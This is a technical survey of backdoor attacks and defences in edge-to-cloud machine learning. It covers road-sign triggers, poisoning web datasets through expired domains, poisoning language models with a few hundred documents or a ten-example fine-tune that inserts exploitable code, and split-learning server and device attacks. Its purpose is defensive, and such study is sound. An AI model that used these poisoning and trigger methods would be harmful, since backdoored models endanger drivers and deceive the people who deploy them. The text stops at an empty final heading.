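# Defending edge-to-cloud machine learning pipelines against backdoors introduced during model and data transmission

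## Edge-to-cloud pipelines and backdoors

An edge-to-cloud machine learning pipeline divides the work of building and running a model between small computers near the source of the data and large ones in a data centre. The small computers, called edge devices, include phones, vehicles, cameras and factory sensors. They gather data and later run the finished model, while the cloud does most of the training. Wingarz, Lauscher and colleagues (2024) explain in *SoK*, a survey of security in edge AI, that training often needs more computing power than edge devices have, while running a trained model needs less, and running it on the device saves bandwidth and time. This division means that data and models keep travelling between machines that different parties own. At each transfer, and during training, someone can plant a backdoor. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that makes the model give the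 attacker's output when a particular pattern, called the trigger, is present, but leaves the model normal on ordinary inputs.

### What crosses the network

*Securing Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) names Tesla's Model 3 as a production car that recognises road signs, and notes that the neural networks behind such systems need a lot of training data. A carmaker can collect this data from cars already on the road. A car's camera photographs a sign, and its computer crops the picture and uploads it to cloud storage, where people or software attach a label such as "stop" or "speed limit". A training job then adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until its predictions match the labels. The carmaker tests the trained model, compresses it to fit the hardware in the car and puts it on a server for every car to download. When the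 signs change or the model proves unreliable, the carmaker repeats the process.

In this version raw pictures go up and a finished model comes down. Other arrangements send different things over the same network.

| Arrangement | What goes to the cloud | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Central training | Pictures, sometimes with labels | The finished model |
| Split learning, in which the car holds the network's first layers and the cloud the rest | Intermediate features, the outputs of the car's layers | Gradients, the corrections for the car's layers |
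| Federated learning, in which each car trains on its own pictures | A model update, the change to the parameters | The combined model |
| Hosting of a model trained elsewhere | The finished model | Predictions |

A person looking at a photograph can notice an odd sticker or a wrong label. But features, updates and finished models are long lists of numbers, and a person can learn almost nothing from reading them about how the model will behave.

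### The BadNets experiment

A backdoored model's clean accuracy is its accuracy on inputs without a trigger, and its attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which it gives the attacker's chosen output. An attacker wants a high attack success rate but also needs high clean accuracy, because a model that misreads ordinary road signs would not be deployed in a car.

The experiment that made the problem widely known dates from 2017. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, considered a customer who cannot afford the hardware for training and hands the job to a cloud provider. The customer fixes the network's architecture and supplies the training data, and the provider returns the parameters. Because the customer does not fully trust the provider, he keeps back a validation set, $D_{valid}$, that the provider never sees, and accepts the model $F$ only if its accuracy there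 reaches a threshold:

$$A(F, D_{valid}) \geq a^*$$

A dishonest provider therefore has to pass this test and still make the model fail when the attacker chooses. Gu and colleagues described the trigger as a function $P(x)$ that equals 1 when an input contains the attacker's chosen property and 0 otherwise. Wherever $P(x) = 1$, the backdoored model must predict something different from an honestly trained one. The provider may change any part of the training procedure but not the architecture, because the customer would check it.

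The road-sign test used 8,612 pictures of American signs in three classes (stop, speed limit and warning) and Faster R-CNN, a standard object detector of the time. The researchers added training pictures in which a small image, about the size of a Post-it note, covered part of the sign, and they labelled the altered stop signs as speed-limit signs. They trained a separate model for each of three such images.

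| Model | Clean accuracy, all signs | Clean accuracy, speed-limit signs | Triggered stop signs read as speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honestly trained | 90.0% | 88.3% | not applicable |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

The last column is the attack success rate. The model with the flower trigger was slightly more accurate overall than the clean model, so it would have passed any overall accuracy threshold that the clean model passed. The model with the bomb trigger was easier to catch than its average accuracy would indicate, because it was twelve points less accurate on ordinary speed-limit signs. A customer who checked each class separately might have rejected it, but would have had grounds to suspect poor training and no particular reason to suspect a backdoor.

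The trigger also worked outside the dataset. Gu and colleagues stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the model labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. In another variant, meant to make the model misclassify signs as any wrong class, accuracy on signs with the yellow square fell to 1.3%. A clean model scored 82.0% on the same altered signs, eight points below its usual accuracy, because the sticker covers part of the sign. Measuring the backdoor's effect therefore requires comparing the attack success rate with a clean model's results on the same altered inputs.

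Retraining did not remove the backdoor either. A backdoored model trained on American signs, then retrained using only clean pictures of Swedish signs, scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% on those with the trigger. A model without the backdoor, retrained the same way, scored 72.7% and 70.2%.

These results come from a nine-year-old detector with three classes, so the exact figures are out of date, but backdoors are still a threat. *Targeted Attacks and Defenses for Distributed Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (2025) reports a backdoor that succeeded 90% of the time after the attacker altered less than a tenth of one vehicle's training data. *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) studies backdoors in driving models that label every pixel of a camera image as road, pedestrian or another vehicle.

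The customer's test misses the backdoor because the validation set holds ordinary pictures, for which $P(x) = 0$, and the backdoor only affects pictures for which $P(x) = 1$. Adding more clean pictures gives a more precise estimate of performance on clean pictures but does not reveal the backdoor. In a smaller experiment on handwritten digits, the trigger was a bright pixel in a corner. Gu and colleagues had first checked that this corner was dark in every ordinary image, so no clean test could have set off the backdoor by accident.

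On real roads, a sign may occasionally have a yellow note stuck to it for innocent reasons. If one sign in a million does, a test on 10,000 pictures has about a 1% chance of including one. Even then, the resulting mistake would be mixed in with the roughly 1,000 ordinary mistakes that a model with 90% accuracy makes. Testing with stickers on purpose would help only if the customer guessed which sticker the attacker had chosen.

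Tests on clean data can reveal some kinds of tampering. For example, the poisoning attack in the 2025 study of traffic-sign systems lowers overall accuracy, which validation measures. But in *A Comprehensive Survey of AI Security Threats*, Cherappa, Cho and colleagues (2026) find that researchers agree clean accuracy alone is a poor way to detect backdoors.

### Three attackers

An attacker on the network path, or with access to storage along it, could plant a backdoor in the carmaker's classifier. This could be a hostile Wi-Fi operator or someone with a stolen password for the storage where pictures wait for training. Rescorla and Korver (2003), in *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations*, a guide for people who write internet standards, assume that an attacker on the network can read every packet and can remove, change or forge packets at will. The attacker described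 here can alter pictures on their way to the cloud or replace the model on its way to the car, but doesn't control the car or the training job.

Another attacker controls a device. This may be malware in the car or the car's owner, who has physical access to the hardware and no time limit. Wingarz and colleagues point out that edge devices are much less protected than central systems, which operators can monitor continuously. From one car, the attacker can send false pictures, features or updates into training that affects every other car. The attacker can also change the copy of the model stored in that car, but this affects no other car.

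An attacker who controls the cloud has the most freedom. This attacker could be the provider, an employee, or an intruder with administrator access. They correspond to the dishonest trainer in BadNets, and they can see all the data, change the training procedure, and deliver the trained model to the whole fleet.

Planting a backdoor and using it are separate acts. Whoever trained the BadNets model would not need access to a car afterwards, because anyone who knew the trigger could activate the backdoor by sticking a Post-it note on a stop sign.

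### What encryption, hashes, signatures and attestation guarantee

A car would normally use Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, for its uploads and downloads. In an initial handshake, the car and server agree on secret keys, and the server proves its identity, usually by signing the exchange with a private key. The two sides then split their data into records and protect each one with the shared keys, so that an eavesdropper learns little beyond its length and the receiver notices any change. Rescorla's *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, the current standard, requires the server to authenticate itself but makes client authentication optional. Unless the carmaker adds its own check, the server therefore cannot be sure that it is talking to a car.

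The protection also ends where the connection ends. Rescorla and Korver give the example of email, which TLS protects between two mail servers but not in the files where each server stores it. TLS likewise does not protect pictures in cloud storage. Sharif writes in an Internet-Draft (a proposal, not a standard) on attestation for AI models that TLS does not protect a downloaded model file against changes after delivery.

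Encryption does not protect against a hostile endpoint. TLS only prevents interference in transit, so it will deliver a model that the cloud trainer has backdoored, or doctored pictures that a compromised car uploads for training, unaltered. Rescorla and Korver write that internet protocols generally assume that the machines at both ends are sound, because protection without that assumption is "extraordinarily difficult".

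A hash covers the file itself, wherever it is stored. It is a short fingerprint that anyone can compute from the file, and it changes if the file changes. The car computes the hash of its download and compares it with the published value. This works only if the attacker cannot edit the published value and somebody makes the comparison. Gu and colleagues found that the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular collection of pre-trained models, did not reliably meet either condition. An attacker able to edit its public wiki could have linked to a backdoored model and listed a valid hash for it. Twenty-two entries had no hash at all. One well-known model did not match its listed hash, probably because its author had forgotten to update the listing, and none of the 24 comments under it mentioned the mismatch.

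A digital signature removes the need for a safe place to publish the hash. The carmaker signs the model's hash with a private key, and each car checks the signature with the matching public key, which was installed at the factory. Someone who replaces the file cannot produce a valid signature without the private key. Gu and colleagues recommended signatures for model collections in 2017. The industry now has a standard format, OpenSSF Model Signing, which the open-source security foundation OpenSSF describes as a way to verify a model's origin and integrity. Its use is uneven, however. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that the chipmaker NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue, but that recipients still have to check those signatures manually during download.

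Even if everyone checks a signature, it shows only that the holder of a key approved the file. Google (2025) recommends checking signatures at every step from upload to deployment, on the condition that the training infrastructure is trustworthy. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examines a gap that opens after training, when someone compresses a signed model by storing its parameters with fewer bits. The old signature does not cover the compressed file, so a dishonest party who does the compression can plant a backdoor and sign the result with its own valid key. None of 198 popular repositories of compressed language models recorded enough for an outsider to reproduce the file exactly under the study's protocol, although Liu and Tsai did reproduce several files after working out the missing settings. A carmaker that compresses and signs its own model closes most of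 this gap, but the signature still does not show whether its training was sound.

Attestation lets a server check what software a distant machine is running. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, describe how a device builds up the evidence in layers. Code in read-only memory measures the program that starts the operating system, typically by hashing it. That program then measures the operating system, which can measure an application. The device signs these measurements, and a verifier compares them with the expected values. The carmaker's server could refuse pictures from any car whose software fails the comparison. Attestation can also cover training. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (2026) describes schemes in which code in a protected part of the processor hashes an operation's inputs and outputs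 and includes those hashes in the signed evidence.

Birkholz and colleagues write that attestation can show a system to be in a good state "for some value of 'good'". A car with unmodified software will still photograph a road sign that someone has altered, and an attested training job will still learn from the picture. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) objects that attested training "only shifts the trust", typically to the maker of the processor, and that so far it has proved workable only for small models and for fine-tuning. The size limit may not matter for a road-sign classifier, which is small by current standards, but pictures of altered signs remain a problem for models of any size.

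Defences against backdoors have four aims. Protecting the transfer means ensuring that the recipient gets what the sender sent, which TLS and signatures do well against an outsider. Checking the training means obtaining evidence, through attestation or by repeating some of the work, that the cloud ran the agreed procedure on the agreed data. Detection means deciding whether a given model, dataset or input carries a backdoor. Of the four, only detection can help a buyer who has just the finished file decide whether to use it. Tolerance means trying to keep the output correct even if the model has a backdoor, without determining whether it does.

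## Training data altered before it reaches the cloud

An image from a car's camera may spend weeks in the car's memory, then in cloud storage, then in a labelling queue before a training job reads it. Anyone who can change it during that time may be able to plant a backdoor without touching the training code. The best evidence on how easily this could happen comes from datasets of web images, where the delay can last for years.

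### Web datasets that change after publication

Many large image datasets are published as lists of web addresses and captions, without the images, because storing images is expensive and copyright or privacy rules may prevent sharing them. Anyone who wants to train on such a dataset downloads the images from the original websites. This allows an attack in which a later user receives a different image from the one the dataset's maintainer saw at the same address. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) named this attack split-view poisoning.

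An attacker can do this without breaking into a website, by taking over an expired domain. Owners lease their domains, and when one stops paying, anyone can take over the name and decide what it returns. The attacker then controls every image the dataset lists under that domain, but not the captions, which stay as the maintainer published them. Carlini and colleagues looked for expired domains in ten datasets and calculated how much of each dataset an attacker could buy. Five of the datasets appear here.

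| Dataset | Released | Images listed | Share on expired domains | Share available for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% |
| CC3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | at least 0.08% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | at least 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | at least 0.10% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | at least 0.01% |

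At July 2023 prices, an attacker could have bought the domains hosting 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, for less than $60 a year. Older lists generally contain more expired domains, but new ones are vulnerable too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and on the day it was released, an attacker with $1,000 could already have bought the domains hosting 0.1% of its images.

Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images, 0.00025% of the total, in their own copy of LAION-400M and used it to train a model that matches images with captions. An attacker could have bought the domains hosting those images for $1,000. The model misclassified a picture chosen in advance in 60% of attempts. Attacks meant to get a chosen picture labeled as not safe for work succeeded more than 90% of the time. Neither attack used a trigger, so these figures are not backdoor success rates, but they show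 that altering a tiny fraction of the training data can change what a model does.

People also still download these old lists. The researchers bought six expired domains per dataset, served no images from them, and logged the requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also searched for signs that somebody had already poisoned the datasets this way. In CC3M, one domain had changed both its owner and its images, but the new owner was a speculator showing advertisements. They found no such domain in LAION-400M.

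Carlini and colleagues contacted all ten maintainers and proposed adding a SHA-256 hash of every image to each dataset's list. Six datasets now include these hashes: CC3M, CC12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. The researchers also added an optional hash check to img2dataset, the download tool that made about three-quarters of the requests they had logged.

The option matters because publishing hashes had achieved little before. PubFig and FaceScrub, two older face datasets, already had hashes, but of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset, only one checked them. LAION-5B once came with hashes, but they covered only the text of each address and caption, not the image itself. Three large datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

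Strict hash checks also discard usable images. Of CC3M's 3.3 million original images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict check would reject the other 62% of the surviving images, including any poisoned ones and those that websites had resized, cropped or re-encoded for ordinary reasons. A perceptual hash, designed to stay the same after small changes, would keep more of the harmless images. COYO-700M uses one, but an attacker can craft a poisoned image that passes the check.

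### A backdoor in vehicle messages

A carmaker avoids most of this trouble by storing pictures instead of links to them. But the pictures come from cars owned by other people, who can alter the pictures before the upload.

*Targeted Attacks and Defenses for Distributed Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* measures what such a source can do when the data are short radio messages instead of pictures. Cars broadcast their position, speed and acceleration, and each car trains a small neural network to tell benign messages from those in a flooding attack on the vehicular network. The data are 64,779 simulated messages from the VeReMi Extension dataset, each with 22 features, spread over 94 vehicles.

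The attacker used a position as the trigger, setting the two coordinates of some training messages to (0, 0), a point inside the simulated area, and changing their labels from malicious to benign. Malicious messages that later claimed to come from that point would pass as harmless. The researchers first tried this on one vehicle training alone.

| Share of the vehicle's data altered | Triggered malicious messages passed as benign | Ordinary malicious messages passed as benign |
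|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.5% | 26.8% |
| 1% | 8.2% | 16.9% |
| 2% | 38.0% | 22.8% |
| 3% | 83.5% | 31.1% |
| 8% | 88.8% | 31.9% |
| 10% | 93.9% | 26.0% |
| 50% | 100% | 65.3% |

The study's headline figure of 90% falls between the 8% and 10% rows. The average vehicle held about 690 messages, so 10% would be about 70 messages.

The success rate climbs most steeply between 2% and 3%. *PCAP-Backdoor* (2025), a study of backdoors in network traffic recorded from connected devices, describes a similar threshold, below which poisoning has little effect, and finds that a trigger lowers it. The vehicle experiment is consistent with the finding about triggers. In a separate test, the researchers flipped one in ten malicious labels without adding a trigger, and the share of attacks that the network missed rose only from 23% to 29%.

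The right-hand column shows why a test on ordinary messages would not have revealed the backdoor, but this is partly because the detector was poor to begin with. It missed more than a quarter of ordinary attacks before any tampering, and that share rose and fell with no clear relation to the poisoning until the attacker altered 40% of the data. The attack success rate was also uneven. It fell to 26% when the attacker altered 2.5% of the data, then jumped to 83.5% at 3%. Differences of a few points between rows therefore mean little.

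The vehicle in these tests was the best performer of the 94, and it was trained without input from the others. When the vehicles shared their parameters with their neighbours and averaged them, attacking ten vehicles gave an average success rate of just over 20%, and reaching 90% required attacking 70. Neither version used a cloud, so the tests don't show whether unaltered data from other cars would give the same protection when a carmaker pools raw data from its whole fleet.

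### How many samples an attacker needs

Earlier work on poisoning the initial training of language models assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. Under that assumption, larger models would be safer, because they train on more text and the attacker would need more documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether this is true by training 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and adding 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and normal text otherwise.

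Success was measured by the rise in perplexity, which is higher for text to which a language model assigns a lower probability. A rise of 50 already meant visibly degraded text. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were not enough for the attack to work. The largest models had trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter one. A possible explanation is that larger models train on more clean text, which dilutes the poison, but also learn from fewer examples, and that these effects roughly cancel.

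The pattern also held for a backdoor that switched the output from English to German, and in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a task. In the fine-tuning test, Souly and colleagues taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The number 250 should not be assumed to apply to other attacks. The researchers chose a backdoor that produces gibberish because it is easy to measure during training. Anthropic, which took part in the study, notes that a backdoor for writing vulnerable code can only be measured reliably after fine-tuning.

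For image classifiers, which are closer to a road-sign system, the numbers can be even smaller. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-driven Sampling* (2023), altering 50 of the 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, gave an attack success rate of 91.8%. The attacker chose which pictures to alter, which helps the attack succeed. Three defences the researchers tried reduced the rate to between 18.7% and 27.4%.

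These results suggest that the protection seen in the vehicle experiment may transfer less well to pooled training. Those vehicles trained separately and then averaged their parameters, which limited the influence of any one vehicle. If a carmaker pools all the data in one training job, poisoned samples affect the shared parameters directly, as they did in the language models. Adding uncompromised cars to the fleet may then do much less to weaken a backdoor, though none of these studies tested that on road signs.

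An attack reported in July 2026 needed even fewer poisoned examples. Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep, fine-tuned an open-weight model, meaning one whose parameters anyone can download. Ten poisoned examples were enough to make it reliably produce code that lets an attacker run commands on someone else's machine, according to Digital Trends, citing The Register. The work took about an hour and cost less than $100, and larger models were easier to compromise than smaller ones. Assodigitale's *Ricercatrice dimostra quanto sia facile avvelenare i modelli AI open-weight* quotes her calling the result "a proper backdoor".

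The figure of ten is hard to compare with 250 because Digital Trends gives no success rate and mentions no trigger. A model that writes vulnerable code for everyone would be compromised but wouldn't have a backdoor in the sense used here. *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes a clearer case, in which Mada fine-tuned five open-weight models to insert malicious code only into specific software projects and behave normally elsewhere. Both demonstrators ran the fine-tuning themselves, so they had far more control than someone who can only slip samples into another company's data. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) acknowledges that there is no public evidence of anyone deliberately poisoning a widely used open model in a real attack.

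A hostile fine-tuned copy of a model has a different hash from the original, so people who accept only the original release are safe from it, as flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* argues in reply to Semgrep. Checking the hash does not help if the original developer's training data was already poisoned.

### Hashes and provenance records

For data from cars, the check has to begin before upload. Each car could hash a picture when the camera takes it and sign the hash with a key stored in the car. The server would recompute the hash just before training and discard any picture that didn't match its signed hash. An attacker with a stolen password for the cloud storage could still delete pictures, but could not alter them unnoticed.

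A hash taken when the picture is captured stops matching once the car crops the picture for upload, just as the CC3M hashes stopped matching when websites resized their images. The carmaker therefore needs a provenance record, a log in which each processing step signs the hashes of its input and output. The log must also include the labels. In the vehicle experiment, the attacker changed both the messages and their labels, and a hash of the message alone would not show that someone had later changed its label from "malicious" to "benign".

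A signature doesn't help if the data were already false when the car signed them. If malware changes a picture before the car computes the hash, the changed version gets a valid signature. So does a picture of a printed photograph that the owner holds in front of the camera. A picture of a real stop sign with a sticker on it is accurate, and it does little harm by itself if a person labels it "stop", since it trains the model to ignore the sticker. The risk is greater if the car also supplies the label.

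Wikipedia has the same problem. It publishes a complete copy of its text twice a month, and many language models are trained on these copies. Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker can predict roughly when an article will be copied and make a false edit just before. Moderators may undo the edit soon afterwards, but it remains in the published copy, where a hash check would not detect it. They estimated that an attacker could get false edits into 6.5% of English articles this way, and up to 25.3% in one other language, though Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing would probably keep the real figure lower.

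One proposed defense is to delay the release of new data. If Wikipedia held each copy for a day and applied moderators' corrections before releasing it, 90% of malicious edits would be caught, compared with 50% after a five-minute wait. A carmaker could likewise hold back new pictures and compare what several cars recorded at the same place. This would expose a single car that sent false pictures, but not a sticker placed at the scene, because all the cars would photograph it.

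Another option is to look for samples that are statistically odd. The vehicle researchers used the median absolute deviation, the typical distance of a value from the middle value:

$$\mathrm{MAD} = \mathrm{median}\left(|x_i - \mathrm{median}(x)|\right)$$

The researchers took a measure of spread scaled to be comparable with a standard deviation, removed every training message whose position lay more than two of these units from the median, and trained on the rest. Detection of triggered malicious messages improved by 38.8% on average. But they applied the test to the two position coordinates, where they had put the trigger, and a real defender would not know which of the 22 features to examine. If the data follow a normal distribution, the rule also removes about one in twenty unaltered values.

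### The 2025 government guidance

Many of these measures appear in *AI Data Security* (version 1.0, May 2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote with CISA (the US civilian cybersecurity agency), the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance is for organisations that use AI in their daily work, particularly defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure.

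Its ten general practices include encryption, access controls and secure deletion, but those most relevant to backdoors concern record-keeping. Organisations should sign the original data, and whoever revises it should sign the revision. Changes should be recorded in a log that allows additions but no undetected edits. A permanently cropped or resized picture is treated as a new entry because its hash no longer matches the original's. Before each training run, the operator should verify the database's certificate and, if the check fails, abort the run and audit the whole database.

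For web datasets, the guidance adopts Carlini and colleagues' proposals that maintainers publish hashes of the data and users discard anything that doesn't match. Pages crawled from the open web have no trusted original to compare against, so the guidance suggests accepting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many different sites. It advises organisations without the resources to vet such data not to use it for now.

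The agencies acknowledge that content credentials, which are signed notes attached to a file about its origin and edits, cannot establish whether the content is true. For data that were false from the start, they recommend anomaly detection, filtering and combining the predictions of several models. Combining predictions becomes a provable defense when the models are trained on separate data and vote on the result. The agencies call filtering at web scale "a best-effort endeavor".

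Some of the guidance fits the evidence on backdoors poorly. To distinguish an attack from ordinary drift, the gradual change in a system's inputs, it tells operators to watch for abrupt changes in performance, but a backdoor causes none until someone uses the trigger. If there are few poisoned samples, the guidance also recommends adding clean data to "outnumber" them so that the model "forgets" them. Five months later, Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents worked just as well when mixed with twenty times as much clean text. Further training on clean text alone did weaken the German-switching backdoor, but slowly, and at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data.

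## Backdoors in the features and gradients exchanged in split learning

A carmaker that trains by split learning never receives the cars' pictures, so it cannot check them for odd stickers or compare what several cars photographed at the same place. TLS protects the intermediate features sent to the cloud and the gradients sent back, but it does not stop a hostile cloud from manipulating the gradients or its own layers, or a hostile car from manipulating the features that the cloud's layers learn from.

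### One training step

Split learning cuts the network in two at the cut layer. The car runs a picture $x$ through its own layers, $f_c$, and sends the resulting features $z = f_c(x)$ to the cloud. The cloud runs the features through its layers, $f_s$, to get a prediction $\hat{y} = f_s(z)$, and compares this with the correct label to compute the loss $L$, a measure of the error. It then works backwards through its own layers, adjusting them, until it reaches the cut and obtains the gradient $\partial L/\partial z$, which gives the change in the loss for a small change in each feature. The cloud sends this gradient to the car, which uses it to adjust $f_c$. *On Feasibility of Server-side Backdoor Attacks on Split Learning* (Tajalli, Ersoy and Picek, 2023) describes a version in which the next car then downloads the updated $f_c$ and takes its turn.

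Somebody needs the labels to compute the loss, and the variants of split learning differ in who that is.

| Variant | What each device holds | Who has the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | Whole examples and the first layers | The server, which receives them from the devices |
| U-shaped | Whole examples, the first layers and the last layers | The devices, which compute the loss themselves |
| Vertical | One part of every example and the first layers for that part | The server only |

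In the U-shaped variant, the cloud runs only the middle of the network and returns its output to the car, which finishes the prediction. The vertical variant suits organisations that hold different data about the same people, such as a bank with income data and a lender with repayment records. *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (Shabbir, Kanpak and colleagues, 2025) recommends split learning for devices with little computing power and sensitive data, but warns that it has no robust way to verify the integrity of training.

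### Can a hostile server plant a backdoor?

Tajalli and colleagues were, to their knowledge, the first to try a backdoor attack from the server in split learning. Their server had the labels, the architecture of the clients' layers, and its own dataset, which was as large as each client's and drawn from the same distribution. The clients were honest, so the server could change their layers only through the gradients it sent them.

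Tajalli and colleagues tested two backdoor attacks by the server in split learning. In the first, the server ran a fake client on images containing the trigger and combined its loss with the honest client's. In the second, it passed half of the honest client's features through an autoencoder, a small network trained to turn ordinary features into triggered ones. The tests favored the attacker by using a large trigger, 8 by 8 pixels on images 28 or 32 pixels wide. The fake client reached a 100% attack success rate on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. It failed in most settings on clothing images and on CIFAR-10, but a few runs did well, and one network reached 78.7% on CIFAR-10 when the client held very few layers. The autoencoder attack failed in almost every setting. The researchers concluded that split learning is "highly resistant" to these attacks.

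They also gave a reason. Imagine one neuron per layer, where the client's last neuron outputs $a = \sigma(u)$ with $u = w\,a_{prev} + b$. The correction to its weight $w$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial a}\cdot\sigma'(u)\cdot a_{prev}$$

The server controls the first factor, but $a_{prev}$ comes from the client's own clean picture. To change $w$ exactly as training on a triggered picture would, the server would have to rescale the gradient by a ratio it cannot compute, and it would face the same problem in every earlier layer. So the server cannot copy that training step exactly, but it might still achieve a similar result in another way, or backdoor the model without changing the client's layers.

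*Chronic Poisoning* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes another attack, called steal-finetune-implant (SFI). The server uses the knowledge in its own layers to train a shadow model, a stand-in for the client's layers that also responds to the trigger. It fine-tunes the shadow model together with its own layers, then sends gradients that pull the client's layers towards the shadow model's behaviour. The gradients no longer have to imitate training on a triggered picture, because a separate network scores how closely the client's features resemble the shadow model's.

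*Dullahan* (Pu, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that does not tamper with the client's layers. The server follows the training protocol and records the features it receives. After training, it builds a rough copy of the client's layers, uses the copy to estimate which features the trigger produces, and changes its own layers to respond to those features. The attack worked even though the copy, when joined to the rest of the network, classified only 55% of pictures correctly, compared with 81% for the real layers.

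| | Tajalli and colleagues | SFI | Dullahan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server has the labels | Yes | Yes | No |
| Server's own pictures | 6,250 to 25,000 | 500 to 2,500 | 5,000 to 6,000 |
| Server knows the architecture of the client's layers | Yes | No | Tested both ways |
| What the server manipulates | Features or loss, and so the gradients | Gradients, to imitate a shadow model | Its own layers, after training |
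| Attack success rate on CIFAR-10 | Low in most settings | 91.8% | 75.4% to 81.4% |

The later attackers therefore knew less than the earlier ones. Pu and colleagues worked in the U-shaped variant, where the server sees no labels. *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes this condition as significantly harder for an attacker. Across three datasets and three networks, Pu and colleagues' attack, Dullahan, had a success rate of 75.4% to 100%, and clean accuracy never fell by more than 1.18 points.

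Dullahan differs from the attack by Tajalli and colleagues mainly in its goal. They wanted a backdoor in both halves of the network, while Dullahan needs one only in the server's half, provided that the trigger still leaves a recognisable mark on the features. Tajalli and colleagues suggested that their own attack worked on MNIST for this reason, since its images are so simple that a trigger survives a few untouched layers. Where the network is split may also matter. At the deepest cut of their ResNet9, the server kept only a pooling step and one layer of weights, whereas Dullahan's server kept most of a 50-layer network and had far more capacity to learn a trigger.

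The evidence for SFI is weaker than one would expect from its headline figure. *IBAS* (Xi, Peng and Tang, 2025) reran the earlier attacks on CIFAR-10 alongside its own. These are the results for a visible patch of the kind used in BadNets.

| Attack | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.20% | not applicable |
| Fake client (Tajalli and colleagues) | 80.40% | 11.91% |
| Autoencoder (Tajalli and colleagues) | 10.49% | 92.42% |
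| SFI | 38.74% | 83.80% |
| IBAS | 86.22% | 96.92% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes of equal size, so a model that gave every picture the attacker's label would score 10% on accuracy and 100% on attack success. The autoencoder row is close to that, which means the attack broke the model and did not plant a backdoor. SFI did better, but a model with 39% accuracy would fail any test on clean pictures. Yu and colleagues reported only a limited effect on accuracy in their own experiments. Xi and colleagues used a different network and had an interest in rival methods doing badly, so the actual effect may be between the two reported results.

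IBAS is close to ordinary data poisoning carried out inside the cloud. In each batch of 32, the server replaces one set of features with features made from its own triggered picture, and also replaces the label. The server needs access to the labels, so the attack would not work unchanged in the U-shaped variant.

SplitGuard is one way for the car to check on the cloud. The car sends some wrong labels on purpose and watches the gradients, which should change noticeably if the cloud is training a classifier but change little if it is pulling the car's layers towards another model. Xi and colleagues designed IBAS to avoid the kind of training that SplitGuard looks for, and Dullahan leaves no trace in the gradients because the cloud follows the procedure until training is over. Adding noise to the training pictures did not help against Dullahan. With the stronger of two noise levels, ResNet50's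 accuracy before any attack fell from 81.3% to 74.3%, while the attack success rate rose from 75.4% to 83.3%.

Pu and colleagues advise clients to examine the server's layers after training. A carmaker can do this if the cloud provider hands over those layers, but not if the provider keeps them and sells predictions. The resistance that Tajalli and colleagues found applies only to the two attacks they tried, so it gives a carmaker no reason to trust a cloud provider it would not otherwise trust.

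### What a hostile device can do

Most research on hostile devices uses the vertical variant, where the server has the labels and each device sees part of every example. VILLAIN (2023) is a well-known attack of this kind. *SecureSplit* (Dou, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who controls one or more devices and has a small set of labelled examples. The attacker cannot see or change the server's labels, so in VILLAIN the attacker first infers which training examples belong to the class the model should be made to output, then adds a small fixed pattern to the features sent for those examples. The examples are correctly labelled, but the server's layers learn to associate the pattern with the class.

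The trigger in this case is a pattern in the features, so a sticker on a road sign would not activate it. The attacker must control a device again when the model is in use. Other attacks, such as BadVFL, put the trigger in the device's raw data.

In Dou and colleagues' tests, VILLAIN reached an attack success rate of 76% on CIFAR-10 and 92% on MNIST when one of four devices was hostile and 1% of the training features carried the pattern. With three hostile devices out of eight, the rate on CIFAR-10 was 97%.

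### Filtering features with SecureSplit

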